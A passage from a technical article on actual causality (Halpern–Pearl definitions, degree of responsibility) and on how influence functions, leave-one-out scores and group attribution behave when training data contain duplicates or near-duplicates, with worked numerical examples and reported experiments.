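| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, "Billy hits" stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
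| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, Billy's rock causes the shattering instead, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. In the third row, Billy's rock can't cause it because "Billy hits" keeps its actual value of 0. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause, and "Billy hits" is the witness.

No witness works for Billy. His rock didn't hit the bottle in the actual run, so if he doesn't throw, every other variable keeps its actual value. Holding any of them fixed at that value changes nothing, and Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle.

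The same procedure would distinguish a working component from a backup that it suppresses. Researchers would record the backup's output on the normal run, then ablate the working component while holding the backup's output at its recorded value to keep the backup inactive.

The 2001 version of AC2 allowed witness variables to take values they never had. Setting Billy to not throw makes Suzy's throw a cause, but setting Suzy to not throw would make Billy's throw a cause too. Halpern and Pearl therefore also required the effect to occur with the witness variables at their new values and X at its actual value, even if other variables went back to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because if Suzy doesn't throw and "Billy hits" goes back to 0, nothing shatters.

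The extra clause admits some odd causes. In one example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun. A loads B's gun, but C shoots instead of B. The 2001 version makes A's loading a cause of death, because it allows a witness in which B shoots and C doesn't. The 2005 version no longer counts the loading as a cause, but it still admits odd causes in elections. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, with none for a third candidate, both earlier versions count the two votes for the runner-up as causes of the winner's victory. This is because, if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, those two votes would have kept the third candidate from tying. The 2015 version rejects these causes because its witnesses contain only values that actually occurred.

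This restriction still allows some strange verdicts. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold fixed that poison was added, the victim would have died without the antidote. All three versions therefore count the antidote as a cause of survival, even though no poison would have been added without it.

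Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock address this by ranking situations by how normal they are and allowing only witnesses whose situation is at least as normal as the actual one. A situation in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote contradicts the story and would rank low. But Halpern concedes that a modeler can make almost any causal claim false by choosing a convenient ranking. For example, the witness for Suzy's throw involves a situation in which Billy, who never misses, throws at an intact bottle and misses. If the ranking excludes that situation, Suzy's throw has no other witness under the 2015 definition and no longer counts as a cause.

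The corresponding worry in a network is that holding one component at its recorded value while ablating another may produce a combination of activations that never occurs on real text. Halpern counts statistical frequency, among other things, toward normality, and in a network we can at least measure it.

### When both causes act

Halpern's example of symmetric overdetermination is a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. Here, "fire" equals "lightning or match".

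Without the lightning, the match still starts the fire. The match is the only other event to hold fixed, and it did fall, so holding it fixed doesn't prevent the fire. The lightning alone therefore fails AC2, and the match alone fails for the same reason. Removing both prevents the fire, but removing only one does not, so the pair is minimal. Under the 2015 definition, the pair is the cause, and each event is only part of a cause.

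Under the two earlier versions, each event is a cause by itself, because they allow a witness in which the match doesn't fall. The versions disagree in much the same way as Schaffer's collectivists and individualists. Halpern sees advantages in both. Calling each event a cause may sound more natural, but the 2015 definition distinguishes this fire from one that needed both lightning and a match, in which each event is a cause by itself. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones, so counting parts of causes under the 2015 definition never gives a longer list than either earlier definition does.

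The 2015 definition is more informative for attribution. It treats two interchangeable documents as a joint cause, which leave-one-out scores miss, and it shows that both must be removed to change the model's behavior.

Judging causes is more complicated when contributions differ in size. Halpern supposes that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Whether each company counts as a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

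| Enough to kill the fish | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B each | A and B each | A and B each |
| 80 kg | A | A, and B if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kg | A |
| 50 kg | neither | A and B each | A and B as a pair |

At 80 kilograms, company B is not a cause under the 2015 version, although the law would usually call it a contributing cause. Dyrkolbotn points out the related oddity that if Jane gives Bob 1% of a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives the other 99%, Jane's dose is a full cause of his death, because he would have lived without it. This definition counts events as causes if they could change the outcome, so a small contribution can qualify in one case while a much larger one in another case does not.

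A deeper problem is that a definition that uses only the equations can't distinguish some cases that people judge differently. Suppose the assassin decides against using the poison, and the bodyguard adds the antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. This equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire, but most people think that the lightning and the match both caused the fire and that the antidote did nothing. Halpern again appeals to normality, arguing that people don't typically put poison in coffee.

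### Which variables the model includes

If the model of the rocks has no variables for the hits, "bottle shatters" equals "Suzy throws or Billy throws". This is the same equation as for the forest fire, so the 2015 definition makes the two throws a joint cause. Halpern's general rule, which resembles Dyrkolbotn's principle, is that a model can show that one event preempted another only if it has a variable whose value would have been different if the other event had been the cause. Lawyers do the same when they use the side on which a bullet entered to argue about whose shot killed someone.

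Additional variables can also change the verdict on overdetermination. Suppose the model of the fire has separate variables for "fire by match alone", "fire by lightning alone" and "fire by both", and the forest burns if any of them is 1. "Fire by match alone" equals 1 if the match falls and lightning doesn't strike. In the actual case both happen, so only "fire by both" is 1. We can therefore hold "fire by match alone" at its actual value of 0 while removing the lightning. There is then no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. The same argument works for the match.

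If the modeler adds only the variable "match alone", and the forest burns when lightning strikes or that variable is 1, then the lightning is the only cause and the match isn't part of any cause. In all of these models, the forest burns under the same combinations of lightning and match.

Halpern considers this dependence on the choice of model a feature. Someone who gives each mechanism its own variable is interested in how the fire started, and a drunk driver's fatal crash can likewise have different causes for a road engineer and a lawmaker. The definition may therefore not settle a dispute about causes, because people can still disagree about which model to use, and Halpern thinks that is what they should be debating.

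Holding an intermediate variable at its actual value does not always reveal that an outcome depends on a cause. Suppose a measure needs only one yes vote to pass, two people vote yes, and a machine adds up the votes. If the machine's total is held at its actual value of 2, the measure passes however the two people vote, so the result still doesn't depend on either of them. The two votes are still a joint cause, and each is only part of it. A transformer's residual stream is also a running total, so holding it fixed hides the effects of the components that add to it.

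Researchers have less freedom in choosing the variables of a causal model for a trained network than for an everyday event such as a fire, because the network actually computes its intermediate values. They still have to decide whether the variables are layers, heads, neurons or combinations of these. A coarse choice can merge a cause with its backup. If the cause and backup are two heads in the same layer, and the layer is the variable, ablating it removes both heads and hides the redundancy.

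### Degree of responsibility

Lists of joint causes quickly become unwieldy. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, any six voters form a minimal cause under the 2015 definition, because six would have had to vote the other way to change the result. That gives 462 overlapping causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* summarizes this redundancy with one number per event.

An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. It is 0 for anything that isn't a cause. This definition is based on the 2001 version of causality, so it scores events one at a time.

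In the 11 to 0 vote, five voters would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before any one of the remaining six was decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. In a 6 to 5 vote, each of the six majority voters has a responsibility of 1, and in a 1,001 to 0 vote, each voter has a responsibility of 1/501. By the same formula, if each of ten documents could have taught a model a fact on its own, each has a responsibility of 1/10.

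The eleven scores of 1/6 add up to nearly 2 rather than 1, so they aren't shares of a total. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, would give each voter 1/11.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the measure to assess fault tolerance. If a system satisfies a requirement in three separate states, each state has a responsibility of 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two. A component whose failure alone would break the requirement has a responsibility of 1, but a component with a score of 1 may still have a backup.

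The scores also depend on the causal model. In the detailed model of the rocks, Billy's responsibility is 0 and Suzy's is 1, even though Billy's throw was a backup for hers. Her score is still 1 because only changes count toward k, and keeping "Billy hits" at its actual value is not a change. In the model without variables for hits, each child's responsibility is 1/2.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) describes responsibility as an attribution score for how much each input feature mattered to a classifier's decision. Calculating the score requires only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works even when the internals are unknown. But when calculated this way, the score corresponds to the model without hits, and it can't distinguish a preempting cause from its backup.

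Responsibility also does not reflect the size of a contribution. In an example from Halpern, one person controls 8 votes and another controls 3. Each can split their votes, but all 11 go to the winner. The second person has a responsibility of 1/2, because a single change, such as the first person splitting 4 to 4, would make the 3 votes decisive. The score would still be 1/2 if the first person had a thousand votes and the second had one. Halpern mentions several possible corrections, including giving variables different weights and calculating the share of possible changes that would make an event decisive, which is 3/8 in the example with 8 and 3 votes. Psychologists have found some evidence that people assign responsibility by something like the original formula, and later evidence that they also consider how many ways there are to make an event decisive.

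### The cost of finding actual causes

Testing whether one variable is an actual cause means searching for a witness, and the number of possible witnesses doubles with every variable added to the model. Halpern proves that this problem is NP-complete under the 2015 definition. Checking a proposed witness is easy, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is harder under the earlier versions of the definition because of their extra clause.

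Finding all the causes requires a larger search. Each variable can be part of the candidate cause, part of the witness, or free to follow its equation, so a model with n variables has about 3ⁿ combinations. That is about 23 trillion for 28 variables and about 5 × 10⁶⁸ for the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2.

Some algorithms avoid checking most of these combinations. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) work backward from the outcome that didn't happen to the combinations of values that could have produced it. They prove that their method finds every actual cause and nothing else. It was practical on randomly generated models with up to 15 yes-or-no variables.

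*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the 2015 definition to neural network predictions. Its variables are features of the input, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income or high expenses, with equations for how the features affect one another. The algorithm groups many possible witnesses together and calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output for the group. If the limits show that the prediction can't change anywhere in the group, the algorithm discards the group. If the limits are inconclusive, it divides the group and repeats the calculation. With a limit of 180 seconds per prediction, the algorithm found all the minimal causes in models with up to 28 variables and finished about two thirds of the cases with 30.

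In their tests, 68.7% of cases had more than one minimal cause, so a method that stops at the first one would often give an incomplete explanation. In a case study on food assistance in the United States, ignoring the connections between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under the model. These results are for small sets of input features, and nobody could run the same search over the heads of a language model, let alone its training documents.

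Both groups point out that the search takes much less computation if it may change or hold fixed only a limited number of variables at once, but it then misses any cause that requires more. A search limited to causes of two variables would find a pair of interchangeable documents but would find nothing if there were ten, because the answer changes only when all ten are removed.

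## Leave-one-out and influence scores for repeated training data

Data attribution methods avoid searching through combinations of documents by scoring each training example separately. The score is usually the leave-one-out effect or an influence-function estimate of it. When the data contain copies, a leave-one-out effect near zero can be accurate. But an influence score can misestimate the effect of a removal, and its derivation shows where the error arises.

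### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical technique to modern machine learning. Their method uses calculus to work out how the trained parameters would respond to a tiny change in a training example's weight, instead of removing the example.

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over N examples. Now give one example, z, an extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimize becomes:

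average loss over all N examples + ε × (loss on z)

When ε is 0, this is the original training problem. When ε is −1/N, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, and the best parameters are those of a model trained without z. Leaving z out therefore means moving ε from 0 to −1/N. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out the derivation in full:

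1. **Start at the minimum.** At the best parameters the gradient of the whole expression is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower it. This holds for every small value of ε.
2. **Follow the minimum as the weight changes.** Raising ε adds a little of g, the gradient of the loss on z, and the parameters must move to cancel it. The effect of a move on the gradient depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Balancing the two gives H × (rate of parameter change) + g = 0, so the rate is −H⁻¹g. Changing z's weight also changes the curvature itself, but that term is multiplied by ε and vanishes at ε = 0.
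3. **Extend the rate to full removal.** Multiplying the rate by −1/N gives an estimated parameter shift of (1/N)H⁻¹g. This is a linear approximation, because it assumes that the parameters keep moving at their initial rate all the way to removal.
4. **Read off the change in the target.** The target f is any smooth function of the parameters, such as a logit or the loss on a test question. Its estimated change is its own gradient times the parameter shift, (1/N)∇f · H⁻¹g. This is another linear approximation, because it treats the target as a straight line in the parameters.

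Many published formulas have the opposite sign because they describe adding weight to an example. Under this convention, a positive influence on the test loss means the example is harmful, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

Researchers estimate the effect of removing a group by giving every member the same extra weight. In the formula, the sum of the members' gradients replaces g, while H and ∇f stay the same, so the group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Heo and colleagues stress that this additivity comes from the linear approximations and is not a property of retraining.

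Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Removing z lets the parameters drift toward values that fit z less well, but only as far as the remaining examples allow. A near-copy of z adds strong resistance, because any drift that raises the loss on z also raises the loss on the copy. Influence functions therefore respond to redundancy by giving each copy a lower score. But they measure the resistance with all the data in place, and don't account for the loss of that resistance when the copies are also removed.

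### Ten copies of one value

A minimal example has one parameter, θ, and a dataset of n copies of the value 1. The loss on each copy is half the squared error, ½(θ − 1)². A ridge penalty of ½θ² pulls the parameter toward zero, its value when there is no data. The total to minimize is n × ½(θ − 1)² + ½θ². Its slope, n(θ − 1) + θ, is zero when θ = n/(n + 1), so with ten copies the fit is 10/11, or about 0.909.

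Using the total loss instead of the average removes the factor 1/N and simplifies the arithmetic. At the fit, the gradient for one copy is 10/11 − 1 = −1/11. The Hessian is 11, with 1 from each of the ten copies and 1 from the penalty. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian gives an estimated change of −1/121, so removing one copy should lower the fit by about 0.0083. Refitting with nine copies gives 0.9, a drop of 0.0091, so the estimate for a single removal is only 9% too low.

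The ten estimates sum to 0.083. Removing all ten copies leaves only the penalty, so the fit falls from 0.909 to zero. The sum therefore underestimates the actual drop by a factor of 11.

| Change to the ten copies | Sum of influence estimates | Actual change in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| remove 1 | −0.008 | −0.009 |
| remove 5 | −0.041 | −0.076 |
| remove 9 | −0.074 | −0.409 |
| remove all 10 | −0.083 | −0.909 |
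| add 10 more | +0.083 | +0.043 |
| add 100 more | +0.826 | +0.082 |

As copies accumulate, the fit rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and so on toward 1, along a curve that flattens out. The influence estimate follows the tangent to this curve at ten copies. Below ten copies, the curve falls much faster than the tangent, so the sum of the estimates understates the effect of removing similar examples, while above ten the curve rises more slowly, so the sum overstates the gain from adding them. With 100 more copies, the estimate predicts a fit of 1.74, although no number of 1s can push the fit above 1.

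In this table, the target is the parameter itself, so treating the target as linear in the parameter adds no error. All the error comes from extending the initial rate of change to full removal. The formula keeps the Hessian at 11, but it falls to 1 once the ten copies are gone. Dividing the sum of the ten gradients by 1 instead of 11 would give the exact value, 0.909.

Influence estimates have a further error when the target is curved. Suppose the target is the loss on a test point whose value is also 1. Removing all ten copies raises that loss from 0.004 to 0.5, but the influence estimates sum to a rise of only 0.0075, which is 66 times too small. Holding the Hessian fixed accounts for a factor of 11. The other factor of 6 comes from treating the target as linear, when the loss is almost flat near a good fit and steep far from it. Heo and colleagues correct for the target's curvature with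 a term for interactions between examples.

Influence scores that overstate the gain from similar examples can lead developers to choose worse training data. In one experiment, Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 13,534 examples selected from a pool of about 270,000. The model solved 19% of the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K after training on the examples with the best ordinary influence scores, compared with 47% after training on a random selection. Its average score over seven tasks was 57.3 with the examples chosen by influence and 63.0 with the random ones. Heo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the examples with the best scores tend to resemble one another. When they used the scores to choose small sets of handwritten digits, the sets consisted mostly of a few of the ten digits.

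### Influence functions in neural networks

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. They tested the estimates on logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets these conditions, with 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. This is good evidence for single removals, but it covers only the case in the top row of the table above, where the straight line is still close to the curve.

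A neural network's loss is not convex, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, since a model with a billion parameters would need a matrix with a billion rows and columns. Zhu and Cangelosi review the standard remedies, which are to replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature and to add a small constant to its diagonal so that it can be inverted. EK-FAC, a widely used method, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. The scores are still additive under these approximations, so summing the scores of copies causes the same problem as before.

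Zhu and Cangelosi also note that influence estimates for deep networks can differ from actual leave-one-out retraining results because of the shape of the loss, random starting parameters and optimization details. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that retraining measures how much an example contributed to the model, whereas a calculation on the finished model can only measure how sensitive that model is to the example.

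Wei and colleagues propose a different standard of comparison for this sensitivity: continuing to train the finished model twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and averaging the difference in outputs over many random orderings. The run on all the data is necessary because a model that hasn't reached a minimum will keep changing even if no example is removed. In their experiments, simple products of gradients sometimes predicted the results well at first, but less well as the extra training went on. Influence functions were more stable, but never as accurate as the simpler methods at their best.

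With repeated data, a model's sensitivity to training examples can fail to reflect their contribution. For example, a model that has learned a fact from ten articles may retain it through a short period of further training without any of them. The finished model would then show little sensitivity even to the whole group, although it learned the fact from those articles.

### Memorization and near-duplicates

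Researchers can avoid these approximations by training many models. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) did this to measure memorization in image classifiers. It defines the memorization of a training image as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability after training without that image. This is the image's leave-one-out effect on itself, also called self-influence. A mislabeled or unusual image can score close to 1, while an image that the model would label correctly without training on it scores close to 0.

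Measuring leave-one-out effects directly for 50,000 images, with a standard deviation below 0.1, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For every image, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't, so each model contributed to the estimate for every image.

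They then looked for memorized training images that raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found at least one for 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and exactly one for 1,298 of these. The but-for test works well for these images because the cause has no backup. The other 97% of test images also depend on the training data, but the data may contain many interchangeable images, none of which makes much difference alone.

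Random subsets partly solve the problem of backups, because they sometimes leave out the backup too. Suppose that two identical images are each enough for a correct answer. With 70% of the data in each subset, the twin is missing about 30% of the time, so each image receives about 0.3 of the full effect instead of zero. The benefit fades quickly as copies multiply. If there are ten copies, the other nine are all missing from only about 0.002% of subsets, and 2,000 models would almost certainly include none of these cases. (Averaging over random subsets is also the idea behind Shapley values.)

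In 2023, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues extended the measure to language models under the name counterfactual memorization, using the loss on a passage instead of accuracy on a label. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested how near-duplicates affect this measure. They used GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions, with five versions of each answer: the original and four copies that each had one token replaced by a random one.

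Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 models, including each record in each model's training set with probability one half. A record's self-influence is the average loss on it among models that hadn't trained on it, minus the average among models that had. To see how much text someone could extract, they also gave a model the question alone and compared its answer with the original. They scored the overlap with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1.

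| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU overlap with the original answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Near-duplicates cut self-influence to about a third and made the overlap about five times as large. The larger overlap is unsurprising, since the model could learn each answer from five versions instead of one. But self-influence is the standard measure of memorization, so a privacy audit based on it would rate the more exposed records as safer. The overlap was still far from perfect and varied a lot between records. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model closely reproduced the original account of how a fish wholesaler had invented it for the American market, but it named the wrong wholesaler and the wrong decade.

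The versions were only partial substitutes for one another, and each additional one must have lowered the loss a little further. If any one version had been enough for the full effect, a record's own presence would have mattered only when all four others were missing, which happens in 1 of 16 training sets. Its self-influence would then have been about 0.09, well below the 0.495 that Meeus and colleagues measured.

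The last row of the table suggests a way to detect redundancy. A unique record affects the loss on itself far more than any other record does, while a record with near-duplicates is affected almost as much by them as by itself. In one case that Meeus and colleagues plotted, the five largest influences on a record came from its five versions. They repeated the analysis with 1,000 image classifiers and 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, without adding duplicates. Among images with above-average self-influence, they looked for the one whose self-influence was most closely matched by another image's influence on it. Its self-influence was 0.6680, the other image's influence on it was 0.6681, and the two pictures were visibly near-duplicates. The next five cases were also near-duplicates. This comparison should work best when there are only a few copies. With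 fifty full substitutes, every influence would be too small to distinguish from noise, so no near-duplicate would stand out.

### Finding the documents that state a fact

Attribution for language models often aims instead to find the training documents that state what the model has said. Yu and colleagues test this in their experiment with invented facts, using a benchmark called CATT. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on documents about 50 made-up functions, each of which always returns one made-up value. The function names and values were new tokens, so the model couldn't have learned about them anywhere else. The documents were about 140 words long and came in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets.

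Yu and colleagues then asked for the output of each function in a format that none of these documents used. If N documents describe the function, recall is the share of them that an attribution method ranks in its top N. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.02.

| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK with less compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
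| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| EK-FAC, corrected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK is a relative of influence functions that compresses each document's gradient to a few thousand numbers. Its recall drops steeply as the number of documents grows, while EK-FAC's drops less steeply and not at every step. BM25, an ordinary text-search formula that doesn't use the model, does perfectly here because the function names are so distinctive. *DATE-LM* paraphrased some of the text in its own test of factual attribution to remove this advantage for word matching.

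Yu and colleagues trace the failures to two features of the usual scores. One is the factor 1 − p in each token's gradient. By the end of training, the model gives the function's value a probability p close to 1, so the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing. At p = 0.99, the factor reduces its gradient to 1% of what it would otherwise be. Koh and Liang had described the same effect in logistic regression, where examples the model fits badly have more influence. The other feature is that the scores average over whole documents, so headings, code and explanation dilute the few tokens that carry the evidence.

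Yu and colleagues address both problems. They replace the usual loss for training documents, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient points in the same direction but lacks the factor 1 − p. They then average only the ten highest token scores in each document.

They show the separate contributions in a harder version of the task, with 50 documents per function and an equal number of distractors. The distractors are one-line documents that copy the format of the test question but describe a different function. For Grad-Dot, which multiplies the gradients of the question and the document, recall was 0.01. Using only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaging over whole documents had favored the distractors partly because they were short.

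The correction doesn't work everywhere. On a task about rules for sorting objects, it raised EK-FAC's average recall from 0.19 to only 0.55. It didn't help standard TRAK, which doesn't score tokens separately and whose recall stayed at 0.07 with 50 documents per function. Keeping about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000 raised TRAK's recall to 0.51, which suggests that compression probably caused much of the drop in its recall.

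Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per function and only 4 times when there were 50. The decline in recall therefore reflects both more documents and fewer repetitions of each.

### A low score and a small effect

When a method ranks a relevant document low, it may have failed to detect its relevance, or removing the document may really make no difference. Yu and colleagues' results show which applies to the made-up functions. Models trained on 5 documents per function answered every held-out question correctly. The training sets are nested, so the 5-document set is the 50-document set with 45 documents per function removed. Since removing 45 documents still leaves enough to answer every question, removing just one would almost certainly make no difference.

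In the 50-document set, each document's leave-one-out effect on accuracy is therefore about zero. A perfect leave-one-out score for accuracy would not rank these documents above unrelated ones, yet the corrected EK-FAC finds all 50. It succeeds by identifying documents that support the answer, whether or not the answer depends on any one of them, rather than by estimating the leave-one-out effect more accurately.

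The example with ten copies shows the effect of dropping the factor 1 − p. The corresponding factor in that example is the distance between the fit and the data, which is 1/11 and shrinks as more copies pull the fit toward 1. Without this factor, each copy's score is 1/11, or 0.091, which is ten times the actual leave-one-out effect. But the ten scores now sum to 0.909, which is exactly the effect of removing all ten copies. The match is exact because the fit is a weighted sum of the data, and it isn't guaranteed in a network. Still, it suggests that the log-odds correction could make scores worse for predicting the effect of single removals and better for choosing groups to remove.

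Yu and colleagues' experiment with real facts fits this expectation for groups. They used a dataset of 1.56 million training examples, with labels showing which facts each example states. For 50 facts, there were 11,522 labeled examples. They removed that many examples according to each method's ranking, retrained a model with 300 million parameters, and measured the drop in accuracy on the 50 facts. Models retrained without any removal had an average accuracy of 86% on these facts.

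| Examples removed | Share of the labeled examples among them | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All the labeled examples | 100% | 9 |
| Top choices of BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Top choices of TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| Top choices of TRAK with log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Top choices of EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| Top choices of EK-FAC, corrected | 28% | 46 |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so the large differences are not noise. Removing every example that states one of the facts lowered the score by only 9 points. For most of the facts, other training data was enough to produce the right answer, so a method could find every labeled example and still miss the data that the answers depended on.

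Some of the larger drops have little to do with the particular facts. Removing the examples selected by the corrected EK-FAC also lowered scores on other facts of the same kind by about 14 points, and Yu and colleagues found that its top-ranked examples include some that teach the general pattern of answers for a relation. Without that pattern, the model may fail on a fact even if examples that state it remain.

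## Sharing credit among groups of training examples

When copies matter only together, researchers can score them as a group. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (*Generalized Group Data Attribution*, 2024) propose dividing the training data into groups, leaving out one group at a time and measuring how the model changes. With 100 groups this takes 101 training runs, however many examples there are. They also doubt that scores for single examples mean much in very large datasets. Removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change a model detectably, and training methods that guarantee privacy are designed to limit how much any one example can change it.

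The credit a group gets depends on how the examples are grouped. If all ten documents that state a fact are in one group, leaving out that group removes the fact, and the group gets full credit. If five are in one group and five in another, leaving out either group still leaves five documents that state the fact, so both groups score zero. Researchers therefore also need to estimate the effect of any set they might choose, and to find the sets that matter.

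### Adding up influence scores

The usual estimate of a group's effect is the sum of its members' influence scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this estimate on logistic regression with five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the estimates fail by grouping similar examples, such as those that shared a feature value. They then retrained the model without each group to measure its actual effect. The sums were usually too small, often by a lot, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 means the orderings agree perfectly).

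Such estimates can be useful even if they get the size of an effect wrong. Koh and colleagues studied a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid contributors, the most prolific of whom had supplied 35,000 examples. When they removed all of that contributor's examples and retrained the model, test performance got worse, as the summed influence had predicted.

They explain most of the error by comparing the sum with a Newton step, an estimate that takes more computation because it removes the examples from the Hessian too. The Newton step is exact when the loss is a squared error. If each of several identical copies supplies a share h of the curvature, the Newton step's estimate of the effect of removing c copies is 1/(1 − c × h) times the sum. In the earlier example, with ten copies of the value 1 and a ridge penalty, h is 1/11, so the factor for removing all ten copies is 11, which is exactly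 the shortfall found there.

The factor also shows how rankings can fail. If there are 100 copies and we remove ten, h is 1/101 and the factor is only 1.1. Two groups of ten copies could therefore have the same summed score but actual effects that differ tenfold, depending on how many copies remain. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the scores ranked groups poorly for this reason, and others in which the estimate had the wrong sign. They could not explain why the scores worked so much better on real datasets than the theory guaranteed.

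### Correcting the sum

An ordinary influence function uses only the initial rate at which the trained parameters change as a group's weight changes. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a term for how that rate itself changes, which tracks the parameters more closely. When they removed half the training data from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, their estimates' correlation with actual retraining was more than 55% higher than that of the sum of ordinary influences.

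For copies, adding a second-order term often corrects too little. The factor 1/(1 − r), where r is c × h, equals the infinite sum 1 + r + r² + r³ + …. Ordinary influence keeps only the 1, and the second-order version keeps 1 + r, which less than doubles the estimate. For all ten copies, r is 10/11, and reaching half the true effect would take eight terms. In a small neural network, Basu and colleagues found that both versions underestimated the effects of groups, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

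In May 2026, Heo and colleagues proposed leaving the estimated parameter shift alone and correcting the target instead. Their estimate for removing a group S is:

(1/N) ∇f · u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

The first term is the ordinary sum. For each example i, uᵢ is H⁻¹ times the gradient of the example's loss, so uᵢ/N estimates the parameter shift from removing that example. The vector u_S is the sum of uᵢ over the group. The matrix H_f contains the second derivatives of the target f and describes its curvature.

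Multiplying out the second term gives one product, uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ, for every pair of examples. If the target curves upward, as a loss does near its minimum, the product is positive when removing either example would shift the model in a similar direction, as measured by H_f, and negative when the shifts oppose each other. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples have a positive product if their labels agree and a negative one if they differ. Adding a group instead of removing it changes the sign of only the first term, so the second of two similar examples adds less than its own score suggests.

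The table shows each estimate applied to the removal of all ten copies. The test loss is half the squared error on a test point whose value is also 1.

| Estimate | Drop in the fit | Rise in the test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| Sum with second-order term | 0.158 | 0.014 |
| Sum with interaction term | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| Newton step | 0.909 | 0.496 |
| Actual retraining | 0.909 | 0.496 |

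The interaction term can't change the estimate for the fit, because the fit is linear in the parameters and so has no curvature. The term slightly improves the estimate for the test loss, but that estimate is still 45 times too small because the formula starts from a parameter shift that is 11 times too small. With the correct shift, the formula would be exact here.

The interaction term does better when the group is added. Adding ten more copies lowers the test loss by 0.0030. Ordinary influence predicts a drop of 0.0075, which is more than the entire loss, and including the interaction term reduces the predicted drop to 0.0041.

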